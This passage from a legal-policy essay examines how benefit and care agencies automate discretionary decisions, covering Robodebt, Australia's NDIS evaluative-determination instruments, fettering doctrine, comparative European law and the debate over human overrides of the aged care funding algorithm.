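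The league also had to decide how much to leave to the system. In the version it adopted for the 2026 season, an umpire calls every pitch, and a team can challenge calls until two of its challenges have failed. In a 2024 survey, only 8 per cent of players and coaches wanted full automation. The umpire behind the plate, like the one in Dworkin's example, used to have the final say, but the system now decides challenged pitches.

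Wang and colleagues argue that enforcement technology is better thought of as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. This is reasonable for baseball, where the league that runs the cameras can also change the rulebook. It may also describe what benefits claimants experience, since someone who gets an automatic refusal has dealt only with the code. But an agency that requires a certificate of uninhabitability has not amended the rule that applies to Ms A, and if the software were the rule, she would have no grounds to say that it was wrong.

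Counting votes can raise similar problems. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) examines an ambiguity in Italy's electoral law using data from the 2022 general election. Everyone who implements the law has to interpret the text independently and can reach a different outcome. Applying Ms A's income limit also requires interpretation, such as deciding which week counts and whether to use pay before or after tax.

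### Colorado and Robodebt

Encoding mistakes have affected claimants. Danielle Citron (2008) reported in *Technological Due Process* that programmers had put hundreds of incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One question for food assistance applicants was whether they were "beggars", a word that, as Escher and colleagues note, appeared in no legal text or administrative guidance. They add that government contractors often leave testing out of their proposals to lower their bids. Careful testing might have caught many of Colorado's errors, because the code departed from rules that a tester could look up.

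Checking code against its specification would not have stopped Robodebt, the popular name for an Australian system that raised debts against people it flagged as having been overpaid benefits. The system relied on averages of people's income from tax records. In a simplified example, a woman earns 1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows 13,000 for the year, which averages 500 over 26 fortnights. The program does this division correctly, but it then counts 500 as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefit and calculates a debt she does not owe.

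*Digital Distortions arising when Encoding Regulation* (Huggins, Witt and Burdon, 2024) attributes the fault to a flawed interpretation of two sections of the Social Security Act 1991. The government had to establish certain conditions before raising a debt, and case law required strong evidence for them. Averages are poor evidence of what a person earned in a particular fortnight, especially as many claimants have irregular incomes. In late 2019, the Federal Court noted in *Amato* that a debt presumed from averaged tax data did not rest on "probative material". The government had raised hundreds of thousands of incorrect debts, and the class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion.

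Averaging can be reasonable. For the claimant whose late wages put her over the limit in Ms A's scheme, a two-week average describes her earnings better than either week's figure. The designers of Robodebt had to decide whether an average was good enough evidence of what somebody earned in a given fortnight. The DWP official made the same kind of judgment about the man with back pain, but only for him and after hearing how he did his shopping, whereas Robodebt's designers made it once for everybody and the program then worked as they had intended.

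The mistake may have had causes besides misinterpretation. Escher and colleagues cite later assessments that attribute the design to a wish to be "tough on welfare" and to reduce spending. If those assessments are right, a better reading of the Act might not have changed the design, because officials had other reasons for wanting it.

### From caseworkers to designers

The Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They argued that in some large agencies computers had replaced the officials who decided individual cases. System analysts and software designers became the key people in these agencies and took over the caseworkers' discretion. Zouridis and Bovens returned to the thesis with Marlies van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (2020).

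The thesis describes well who settled questions in practice under Robodebt. It is less accurate if discretion means the authority to choose among lawful outcomes. Colorado's programmers had no authority to add the question about beggars, and Robodebt's designers had no authority to presume a debt from an average. A legislature can authorise an agency to settle some matters in advance, but programmers do not gain that authority by writing the code.

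Some of the caseworker's judgment also passes to people outside the agency. If the program relies on Ms A's own answer, she interprets the phrase herself. If it relies on a certificate, the housing inspector in effect decides her claim, though he may never have heard of the scheme and has no reason to ask about her oxygen.

An officer who reads "use" too narrowly refuses only the claimants whose files she handles, and a colleague may read it more generously. If the software uses a narrow definition, everyone in Ms A's position is refused until somebody changes it. But a single definition is easier to find and challenge than the habits of fifty officers, provided the agency has recorded which reading it chose. Huggins and colleagues recommend that coders document such choices so that outsiders can review them. If the agency had noted that it treats a home as lost only when the building itself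 is unfit, Ms A could argue on appeal that this reading is too narrow. Without the note, she might learn only that the system had found no certificate for her flat.

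## Settling evaluative judgments in advance

A legislature can give an agency the authority that Robodebt's designers lacked. The agency might then decide once, in general terms, which circumstances amount to exceptional hardship, and have a program apply that judgment to every claim. If this works, a condition that calls for evaluative judgment doesn't require an officer to assess each claim, because someone has already made the judgment without meeting the claimants.

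### The Australian disability insurance amendment

In August 2026, Australia gave this power to the agency that runs the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS). The scheme pays for personal care, equipment and other support for people with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March, according to the Parliamentary Library's digest of the amending bill (2026), and the agency handles more than 660,000 payment claims a day.

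The bill received Royal Assent on 20 August (abilityNEWS), and the Federal Register of Legislation (2026) lists the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* as in force. Its automation provisions, new sections 59B to 59E, commenced a week after assent. The government explained them to the Senate in the *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (Parliament of Australia, 2026). They appear to have passed as described there, since *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026), a fact sheet on the Senate's last amendments, lists no change to them.

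The Act lets a program make an "evaluative determination", which means exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind. Such a determination is one step in a decision, not its outcome. The definition is very wide. For example, the agency can pay a claim only if its chief executive is satisfied that the claim arrived in time, and being satisfied is a state of mind. A clerk who compares two dates therefore makes an evaluative determination, even though Turing would have described her work as pure computation.

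Before a program can make such a determination, the chief executive must arrange in writing for its use and cannot delegate this task. The chief executive must also make a "standard operating procedure instrument", which lists circumstances and the determination that follows from each. For every entry, the chief executive must be satisfied that the determination "must always be made" in that way when the circumstances exist, and that the circumstances are objective enough for a program to detect. The agency must publish a draft on its website seven days before the chief executive makes the instrument, and the final version goes on the public register.

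So far the Act allows this only for grouping the supports in some participants' plans and for paying or rejecting claims. The minister can add other provisions, though Parliament can disallow them. According to the memorandum, the government is considering adding the age and residence tests for joining the scheme. It left out the new method of setting participants' budgets because it had not finished designing the process.

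### The decision logic

The government illustrates the method with lettered circumstances. If A, B, C or D is present, the answer is always yes, and if E, F, G or H is present, it is always no. A claim that fits none of the eight goes to a person. The memorandum gives routine claims for assistive technology as a practical example. A program could approve an item that costs less than a set amount, appears on an approved list and is consistent with the participant's plan. It would send any other claim to an official.

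A flow chart in the memorandum turns this into five questions:

1. Has the chief executive authorised a program for this provision?
2. Has the chief executive made an instrument for the determination?
3. Does the case fall within the listed circumstances?
4. Are those circumstances objective enough for a program to ascertain?
5. Does the instrument prescribe an outcome for them?

The program cannot decide a claim if the answer to any of these questions is "no". Only one of them, whether the case falls within the listed circumstances, concerns the claimant. The chief executive can answer the others once, when writing the instrument, and those answers then apply to every claim. In practice, the program compares each claim with the list and refers it if nothing matches, and nobody checks whether a matching claim is unusual.

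The chart also has no step for a claim that matches entries on both the "yes" and "no" sides. If A always means yes and E always means no, then either nobody can be in both circumstances or one of the two rules is wrong. With four entries on each side, the drafters have sixteen pairs to check. The assistive technology example avoids this problem because it has no entries for "no", so the program can approve a claim or pass it on but cannot refuse it.

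The government does intend programs to refuse some claims, such as those that would exceed the funding in a participant's plan. It also gives the deadline for claims as an example of an objective test. From 1 December 2026, the Act cuts this deadline from two years to 90 days. As the Justice and Equity Centre points out in its explainer on the bill (2026), the bill as introduced allowed late claims in exceptional cases. The number of days does not show whether a case is exceptional, so an instrument that listed "more than 90 days" under "always no" would reject a participant who had spent those months in hospital. It would be safe to treat a delay of more than 90 days as a reason to send the claim to a person.

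### An instrument for Ms A's rule

Suppose the agency that runs Ms A's fictitious scheme had the same power. Its instrument would leave out the income limit, because an instrument may deal only with evaluative determinations. It would have to cover the home, the hardship and the amount, and a sensible drafter might produce something like this:

```
Has the claimant lost the use of her home?
    Always yes if
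        A  the fire service has recorded the building as destroyed
        B  an evacuation order has applied to it for 7 days or more
    Always no if
        E  no damage is on record and nothing bars her from entering
        F  she was already living somewhere else

Is she in exceptional hardship?
    Always yes if
        C  the council has put her in emergency accommodation
        D  she has a child under 5 and nowhere to stay tonight
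    Always no if
        G  she has savings of more than 10,000
        H  an insurer is paying for somewhere to stay

How much should she receive?
    1,200 if both answers are yes
    nothing if either answer is no

In any other case: refer to an officer
```

A family in emergency accommodation after their house burned down matches A and C, and the program pays them at once if their income is low enough. The man whom a court ordered out of his house matches nothing under the first question, because the court order bars him from entering. His claim goes to an officer under the referral clause, which is meant for such cases.

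Ms A matches E. Her building has no recorded damage and she can enter it freely, so the program refuses her and no officer sees the file. E may well have looked like the safest entry in the instrument. A program can check it against registers, and it agrees with every past decision if the office has only dealt with fires and floods. The chief executive could honestly have been satisfied that people have not lost the use of their flats if the flats are undamaged and they can enter them.

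The referral clause cannot help her because it covers only claims that the list leaves out. E is over-inclusive in Schauer's sense, and Hart's point about foresight is particularly awkward for the instrument because a kind of claim the drafters did not imagine may fall outside all their descriptions and go to a person, but may equally well fit one of them.

The instrument also errs in the other direction. The man who burned down his own house could match A and C and receive 1,200. A family in emergency accommodation with 11,000 in savings matches both C and G, so the instrument requires both a yes and a no on whether they are in hardship.

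Deleting every "always no" entry would be the simplest repair. The program could then pay claims but not refuse them, and Ms A's claim would go to an officer, along with those of everyone else whose home is intact. The arsonist would still get his money, but the agency could try to recover it later, whereas Ms A might die before anyone corrected a refusal. Officers would have to spend time on the extra claims, and an agency that bought the program to deal with many weak claims might not accept that.

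The line about the amount has a different problem, which is that it gives 1,200 to everyone who passes, when an officer might have given one claimant 300 and another the full sum. No fact makes 1,200 the right figure for all of them. The drafter has replaced the officers' discretion with a fixed amount, which may be fairer than leaving the choice to fifty officers but doesn't describe how they would have chosen.

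### Whether the program judges anything

The government says in the memorandum that the law does not allow a computer to take "any subjective action", and that truly discretionary or evaluative matters stay with people. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the minister could automate decisions that would ordinarily rely on human judgement and evaluation, iTnews reported.

The government is right about what the program does. In Ms A's case, it checks whether any damage is on record and whether anything bars her from entering, and neither check requires an opinion. But E is an evaluative judgment that a person with a sound, open flat has not lost the use of it, whatever else is true of her. The chief executive made that judgment when signing the instrument. Nobody made an evaluative judgment about Ms A, so Santow is also right that her claim no longer involves human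 evaluation.

Whether this is a loss depends on how often a listed circumstance actually settles the answer. If a claim arrived on day 30 of 90, nothing else about the participant could make it late, and a second look by an official would add nothing. Savings of 11,000 usually rule out hardship, but not for somebody who must spend them on an operation next week. Other facts can outweigh almost anything that counts against hardship, so a careful chief executive would find very little to put under "always no". Circumstances that always establish hardship may be a bit easier to find.

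The Act may not require that much care. The chief executive must be satisfied about "always", and also that the instrument is consistent with how the chief executive "may" make the determination. Elsewhere in the memorandum, the government describes the instrument as reflecting how the chief executive *would* decide. The difference matters most for discretion. An officer may lawfully refuse the full 1,200 to almost any single claimant, so an entry that refused it to all of them could be consistent with what she may do, even if she would never have refused them all.

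The Act treats what the program does as the chief executive's own action and leaves existing rights of review in place, so Santow's further claim that an automated decision would be harder to review seems wrong on paper. But the Act does weaken one possible challenge. The chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that the program does only what the chief executive could validly do, but failing to take them does not invalidate the program's decisions. The government says this is necessary for certainty because the agency makes thousands of automated decisions each day. That is a fair concern about payments, but a weaker argument for any eligibility decisions the minister may add later.

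Disability organisations mostly object that the government is legislating for automation before Parliament has adopted a general framework for automated decisions. In a submission for the Australian Federation of Disability Organisations, Hall (2026) asked the Senate to delete the bill's automation provisions until such a framework was in place. The submission acknowledges several of the safeguards, including the published instrument. Georgia van Toorn, an NDIS expert quoted by the Parliamentary Library, wants any such system to support professional expertise and be flexible enough for individual circumstances. An instrument made of "always" entries allows for individual circumstances only where it refers a claim.

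Publication is an improvement on what many agencies do now. iTnews reports that Australia's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing so. If Ms A's agency had to publish its instrument, a welfare adviser could read E before anyone applied and ask what would happen to people on home oxygen, a question someone might not think of in seven days.

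### The rule against fettering

Long before agencies used software, judges in Britain and Australia held that an official with discretion may adopt a policy for using it, but must not follow the policy so rigidly that she stops considering the individual case. Lawyers call following a policy this rigidly "fettering" the discretion.

The leading case is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The ministry could make grants towards new industrial equipment, but its policy was to pay nothing for items costing less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at roughly £20 apiece. It argued unsuccessfully that the ministry had fettered its discretion. Lord Reid accepted that a department with many similar applications would develop a policy so precise that it could be called a rule. He saw nothing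 wrong in that as long as the authority would listen to anyone "with something new to say". Viscount Dilhorne doubted even the need to listen, because he thought it rather pointless to consider applications that were bound to fail under the policy.

In *Green v Daniels* (1977), a school leaver in Tasmania had claimed unemployment benefit. The law required the head of the department to be satisfied that she had taken reasonable steps to find work, but the department's manual told officers not to treat school leavers as eligible until the summer holidays were over. Justice Stephen, sitting alone in the High Court of Australia, held that the department could not apply this general rule instead of considering whether she had taken those steps.

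An instrument could state the manual's rule as "left school this term: always no". Under the disability Act, a court would have to decide whether Parliament had now permitted such an entry. Parliament plainly meant some determinations to go the same way every time, and a judge might conclude that it had set aside the rule against fettering for the listed circumstances. But the instrument must also be consistent with how the chief executive may decide, and a chief executive may not refuse to consider the individual. On that reading, an entry is lawful only if nothing a claimant could add would change the decision.

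The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) that Senate committees will look for systems that may fetter a discretion "by inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". Its examples of decisions that involve judgement include whether somebody has made reasonable efforts, which is close to the question in *Green v Daniels*. In an earlier version, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2025) wrote that the risks generally grow with the amount of human cognition a decision requires.

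A program cannot take account of something new, as Lord Reid asked, unless its designers provided a place to record it. People could listen afterwards. The chief executive may replace a result that is not "correct or preferable" and backdate the new decision to the date of the original, and claimants can seek review wherever the Act already allows it. But British Oxygen was a large company with lawyers, and it could present its case for the cylinders. If the agency listens only after a refusal, it hears only from claimants who complain, and a person who cannot run her oxygen equipment may not be among them.

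### A grid for disability claims

In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed an agency to settle part of a disability claim in advance. Under the Social Security Act, a person is disabled only if she cannot do her old job or, given her age, education and experience, any other kind of work that exists in the national economy. Vocational experts used to testify at hearings about which jobs a claimant could still do, and similar claimants got different results. In 1978 the government replaced much of this testimony with a set of tables, usually called the grid. Each row combines a level of physical ability with an age group, education level and type of work experience, and gives a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled".

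Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, was 52 and had a limited education. The official who heard her claim found that she could do light work, and the matching row of the grid meant that she was not disabled. An appeals court ruled that the agency had to identify particular jobs she could do, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. Justice Powell reasoned that Campbell's own abilities had to be assessed at a hearing, but that the question of which jobs exist for people with given abilities is the same in every claim. The agency could therefore answer it once, by regulation, instead of hearing evidence on it each time. It still had to let claimants show that the grid did not fit them, and to assess individually anyone whose limitations no row described.

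"Exceptional hardship" can be divided similarly. An agency could settle for all its officers how long people in a given condition can safely go without home oxygen, since this is a medical question with much the same answer for each of them. The agency would still have to find out how ill Ms A is and whether a neighbour has power.

The comparison only partly supports the Australian law. "Light work" is an evaluative finding, and a person has to make it before anyone can use the grid. Australian instruments may list only circumstances that a program can ascertain, so the claims they cover can be decided without a person. Justice Marshall agreed that the grid was lawful but thought the official had not asked Campbell enough about what she could do. If he was right, she was placed in the wrong row, and reading the table correctly could not have fixed that.

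The Court reached a different result for children in *Sullivan v. Zebley* (1990). The agency compared a child's condition with a published list of impairments and refused the claim if the condition neither matched a listed impairment nor was equally severe. Adults who failed the same comparison got an individual assessment, but children did not. The Court held by seven votes to two that this was unlawful, because the statute covered any child whose impairment was as severe as one that would disable an adult. The list worked well for identifying children who should be paid, but the agency was wrong to refuse every other child without further assessment. In the Australian assistive technology example, those claims would go to an official.

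### Italy, Finland and Germany

Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, has come closest to the view that officials can exercise judgment in advance. Teachers had challenged an algorithm that assigned them to schools, often far from home, in ways that seemed to ignore their preferences and that nobody could explain to them. In judgment 2270 of April 2019, the court held that an authority cannot hand its discretion to software, and that discretion belongs in the design of the tool. In judgment 8472 that December, it saw no reason in principle to limit algorithms to non-discretionary decisions. It required the authority to make the algorithm intelligible, ensure that a person could check and correct the result, and prevent discrimination.

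The April judgment also requires the rule in the software to provide a reasonable and definite solution for every possible case, even the most improbable, because a computer has no discretion to fall back on. This is feasible for assigning teachers, where the inputs are scores, preferences and vacancies. For hardship, designers would need the foresight that Hart thought lawmakers could not have. The Australian drafters were wiser to provide for referral, though E shows that referral doesn't remove the need for foresight.

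Under section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically if it has determined in advance that nothing in the matter calls for case-by-case discretion, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. People must write the processing rules beforehand. Under the second option, an officer could judge Ms A's home and her hardship and choose the amount, and a program could check the income and issue the decision. This is the arrangement in which the officer enters true or false and the program does the rest. The first option is riskier, because an authority that thinks only of fires and floods could decide in advance that claims about intact homes need no discretion.

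German law looks the strictest. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG) permits a fully automated decision only where legislation allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a *Beurteilungsspielraum*, a margin within which the courts will not replace the authority's judgment with their own. The words "may" and "up to 1,200" give Ms A's officer discretion, so under this section a program could not decide her claim alone.

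Section 35a does not bar automation of every decision that requires judgment. German courts usually decide for themselves whether a vague statutory term applies, and where they do, the authority has no protected margin. If the rule said that an officer *must* pay exactly 1,200 to anyone in exceptional hardship, somebody would still have to weigh how bad the claimant's situation was, but section 35a would no longer prevent automation if another statute permitted it. The bar depends on who has the choice or the final say, as with Dworkin's umpire, and not on how much judgment the decision takes.

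Germany's social code has a looser rule for benefits. Section 31a of its tenth book (SGB X) allows full automation whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It does not mention discretion, though one could argue that discretion always supplies such a reason. The looser rule applies to people who depend on the state for their income, but the section also requires the authority to consider relevant facts that a claimant has stated and that the automated procedure would not have found. If Ms A wrote on the form that her oxygen equipment had no power, the agency would have to consider it, whatever its list provided for intact flats. This is closer to Lord Reid's willingness to listen than anything in the Australian flow chart. It protects her only if she knows that the oxygen is worth mentioning and the agency has some way to notice that she did.

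### The Australian private member's bill

A bill before the Australian Parliament would move the country towards the German bar. Kate Chaney, an independent member, introduced it on 7 September 2026 and explains her reasons in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). She wants one standard for the whole government and cites an aged care tool whose results nobody could override. According to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a site that tracks parliamentary business, the bill would prevent agencies from automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions (*Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). It would apply to automation that other laws authorise, so it could cover the disability instruments.

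Chaney does not oppose automation itself. In her speech to the House, she accepted that a program can process routine, rule-based decisions faster and more consistently than people alone (*No more Robodebt*, The Medical Republic). The government has meanwhile asked the Attorney-General to lead work on its own framework (iTnews).

Any general bar needs a workable definition of what it forbids. If drafters borrowed the disability Act's definition of "evaluative determination", a program could not even confirm that a claim had arrived on day 30, because being satisfied of that is a state of mind, which the definition covers. A narrower definition would have to let a program decide the date but not "exceptional hardship". The drafters would then have to classify "has lost the use of her home", probably with a house fire in mind.

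## What the caseworker contributes when a system produces the result

An agency can decide in advance which conditions a program may settle and still not know what its staff will do once the program is running. A caseworker usually deals with the software twice, first when she enters what she has learned about the claimant and again when she receives a result, which she may be able to change. If Ms A's officer enters "no damage" and the system returns a refusal, the officer has already used some judgment in choosing that entry, and she might use more in deciding what to do about the refusal.

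### Fitting a life into fields

Caseworkers for Ontario Works, the basic social assistance programme in the Canadian province of Ontario, enter clients' details into case-management software, which works out what each client should get. In *Displacement as Regulation* (2017), the legal scholar Jennifer Raso studied their decisions and argues that the software displaced their discretion without eliminating it. Caseworkers had to translate clients' circumstances into data fields, and when a result seemed wrong for a client, they looked for entries that would produce the one they thought right.

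Suppose Ms A's officer fills in a field called "condition of dwelling" with two options, "habitable" and "uninhabitable". If she chooses "uninhabitable" because Ms A could die there without oxygen, she has interpreted the field and, through it, the rule. If she enters 450 for the man who earns 451, she has falsified a record to get round a limit she dislikes. Nothing in the database distinguishes the two entries, and the program processes both the same way.

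Even an honest entry of this kind causes problems. "Uninhabitable" doesn't mention the oxygen, so the file would lack the officer's reasons and a tribunal could not examine them. The result would also depend on how well she knew the software. A new colleague who took the options literally would enter "habitable" and turn Ms A away, and an auditor who checked only the calculations would not find the inconsistency.

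The caseworkers in Trelleborg, the Swedish town that automated its social assistance decisions, may have had less reason to work like this, because software can calculate the national norm while a person judges which personal expenses are reasonable. Where a scheme has no such division, or the software ignores it, the data fields may be the only place left for caseworkers to use their judgment. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen concluded that automation had mostly improved how Trelleborg's staff used their discretion, especially in ethical, democratic and professional terms. They left the long-term effects, and the influence on fair and uniform decisions, to later research. But the people they interviewed included Trelleborg's politicians and managers, who had some interest in describing their well-known project favourably.

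### The Integrated Assessment Tool

In Australian aged care, assessors enter the information but have no authority to change the result. Support at Home, a national programme that pays for care in older people's own homes, began on 1 November 2025. An assessor interviews the person and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the level of funding and another sets the person's priority for receiving it, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

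There are eight levels of funding, from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. An error of one level can change funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year, according to an analysis in the Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*.

According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law, the algorithm takes account of what the person can do, how well her needs are already being met, and "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of others with similar needs. The scheme's legal rules set out how the first two work, but they do not contain the regression equations (formulas fitted to data) that bring in the compounding factors. One official wrote in October 2025 that independent experts could still examine the algorithm because it was "not a black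 box model".

The assessor needs judgment to complete the questionnaire. It contains 11 clinically validated tests, covering areas such as mobility, memory and depression, and she decides which ones the person needs. She may also have to decide how to record a woman who can dress herself on good days but takes forty minutes and is in pain afterwards. These decisions require her to evaluate as well as observe, and they affect the funding level, but once she has entered them, her opinion of what the level should be no longer counts.

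The software has an override function, which asks the assessor for a reason. In the manual that took effect with the new scheme, the department limited overrides to short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, and to residential care. It told assessors not to use them to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support. It also planned to monitor overrides and raise any improper ones with the organisations that employ the assessors. An override in the full sense requires both legal and practical power to replace a result. These assessors were able to operate the function but had no authority to use it to change the level of ongoing home support, the decision that mattered to most of their clients.

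The department's staff prepared answers to expected objections, including how anyone could trust the algorithm after "removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". They replied that assessors still used their judgement when completing the questionnaire, and that the department would keep the algorithm under review. Assessors could not override a result for an Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander client either, but should consider the culturally appropriate tests.

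### The government's case for consistency

The department makes a respectable case that the fixed result is fair. It argues that people with similar characteristics and needs should get the same funding, and that an algorithm built on more than 22,000 assessments can allocate money consistently. Funding is also limited. If some assessors often raised their clients' levels and others did not, people's funding would depend on who visited them, and the generous assessors would use up money that other people were waiting for.

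However, the algorithm guarantees consistency between records rather than between people. Two assessors may give different answers about the woman who takes forty minutes to dress, and the algorithm will then treat her as two different cases. It also gives the same level to people whose answers match, even if they differ in ways the questions do not cover. The questionnaire therefore determines who counts as similar when the department says that similar people get similar funding.

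Removing the override may also shift judgment back to data entry. An assessor who is convinced that a client needs level 5 but expects the system to assign level 4 could then change the result only by changing what she enters. The example of the Ontario caseworkers suggests that some assessors will do this. It would be harder to detect than an override, because assessors don't have to give a reason for describing somebody's balance as poor rather than fair.

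The 22,000 assessments support the fixed result less strongly than the department's answers imply. They came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the department and gave an opinion mainly on whether the data suited a classification system that would run alongside ordinary funding assessments. They considered it important that a person might still make the final funding decision. Their remit did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace that person. They also advised running such a system for a period without letting it affect funding.

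Taylor Fry also found gaps in the trial data. Assessors had used the tests for incontinence and depression with fewer than 3 per cent of participants, probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. They had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them. EconoTimes reports that the department later used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to change the algorithm. The larger dataset still consists of what assessors recorded and does not show whether people received the care they needed.

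According to the Hindustan Times analysis, better evidence would come from assessing many older people, seeing what care they needed, and then checking whether the services they received had good results. There is no public evidence that anyone did this for Support at Home. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with given answers would need. Experts can disagree about these estimates, and each of the 11 tests has its own error rate. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that the government had turned it into a prescriptive algorithm.

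### Complaints and a vote in the Senate

By April 2026, about 800 people had asked for a review of their assessment under the new system, Hindustan Times reported. The Nationals, an opposition party, said in the press release *Coalition puts the care back into aged care* that review requests had risen nearly six-fold in a year. The industry body Ageing Australia said it had given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, and an advocacy network had received hundreds of complaints, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*.

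These figures do not measure how often assessments are wrong. If assessors were still completing about 200,000 assessments a year, 800 requests would be a very small share. But an older person who gets too little may not know that the level is wrong, and has only 28 days from the decision notice to ask for a review. Families often do not know how the scoring led to the result, so they struggle to say what is wrong with it. However, some of those who complained had probably received what the rules intended and hoped for more.

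The clearest problem concerned motor neurone disease, which causes paralysis and can progress very fast. A questionnaire records what someone can do on the day of the visit, but a person with this disease may be able to do far less a few months later. Senator Paul Scarr described one such case in *Senate Speech*. The Aged Care Guide reports that on 3 June, after the tool had repeatedly failed to identify urgent cases, the government announced a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, maintained that the tool was working as intended.

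The pathway amounts to a new entry in a list, much like those in the disability insurance instruments. It helps people whose diagnosis someone anticipated, but a person with another fast-moving illness has to wait until enough people in the same position have complained. An assessor who could override the system could have responded to the first such case she saw.

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill, sponsored jointly by the Greens, the Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock, to restore the override (Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) gives the date). The bill would let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believed the tool had under-identified a person's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the agency had used the tool, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could ask for a backdated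 reassessment. The bill had not changed the law by late October.

As Aged Care Insite describes it, this override would mainly let an assessor raise a level she thought was too low. The reported wording does not give her the power to lower one she thought was too high. This is like deleting the "always no" entries from the instrument for Ms A's scheme. It also partly supports the government's argument, since assessors who could only raise levels would tend to increase spending, and clients of cautious assessors would get less.

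Just before the vote, the government said it would allow human intervention in "outlier" cases. In October it announced a further review route for people in exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. Aged care organisations replied that assessors should be able to use professional judgement in every assessment. The disagreement is partly about who identifies exceptions. An escalation route works only if the assessor or the family recognises a case as unusual and an official who has never met the person then agrees. With an ordinary override, the assessor who has just spent an hour or two at home with the person could correct the result herself.

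### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on 26 October 2026. He concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as writing that a reasonable person would "lack confidence that the system is in fact fair and consistent", which challenges the government's main argument. Anderson also doubted that the department had understood the legal framework it had created.

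Much of Anderson's criticism was that the public could not find out how an assessor's entries led to a result, and he called the tool a "technological black box" for this reason. The department had published details of the funding algorithm on 6 October, but he said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce results from them. The official who had denied a year earlier that the model was a black box may have been right about how the equations worked, but that does not help outsiders who cannot obtain them.

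Anderson also found that the trials and consultations the department cited had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department had not complied with two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, the scheme that raised debts from averaged incomes. One called for a way to seek review, with plain-language explanations and published business rules, and the other for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

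He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct, or establish how often people received a wrong one. Orange City Life reports that many of the questioned results were inappropriate, but this is not a measured error rate. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs. Social Mag (2026), a French publication that describes the case, rightly adds that one account is not a statistical evaluation. The report is strong evidence that nobody could properly check or correct the system, but it does not show whether the algorithm does worse than assessors would.

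Anderson recommended changing the law so that the officials who formally approve assessments could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. However, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, the department had not verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. An override would therefore give more influence to people whose qualifications the department had not verified. But these people already enter the information the system uses, so any lack of skill affects the results with or without an override.

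The department only noted the recommendation and pointed to its narrower process for complex cases. Ministers said an independent review of the assessment system would report in the first half of 2027. In an interim report in November, a Senate committee also called for an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms (summarised in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*). Senators from Labor, the governing party, reserved their position until the final report.

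### Whether people use a power to override

If Parliament restored the override, assessors could correct results they disagreed with, but we cannot infer from this how often they would. In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. A clerk asked questions, and a computer calculated the profile from the answers. The clerk could change the profile if it seemed wrong.

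Clerks in Poland changed the profile that the computer assigned to an unemployed person in 0.58 per cent of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland*, a 2015 report by Jędrzej Niklas, Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska and Katarzyna Szymielewicz for the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Common explanations for the low rate are that the clerks had little time, worried about what supervisors would say and believed the computer was objective. Poland abandoned the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for it.

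A low rate of overrides could also mean that the profiles were nearly always right. If the computer gave 5 people in every 100 the wrong profile, the clerks would have missed about 88 per cent of the errors, even if every change they made was a correction. If only 1 in 200 profiles was wrong, the same rate could mean that they caught every error. Telling which is closer to the truth would require an independent check on a sample of cases. The rate also leaves out cases where a clerk recorded an answer differently to get the profile she wanted, as caseworkers did in Ontario.

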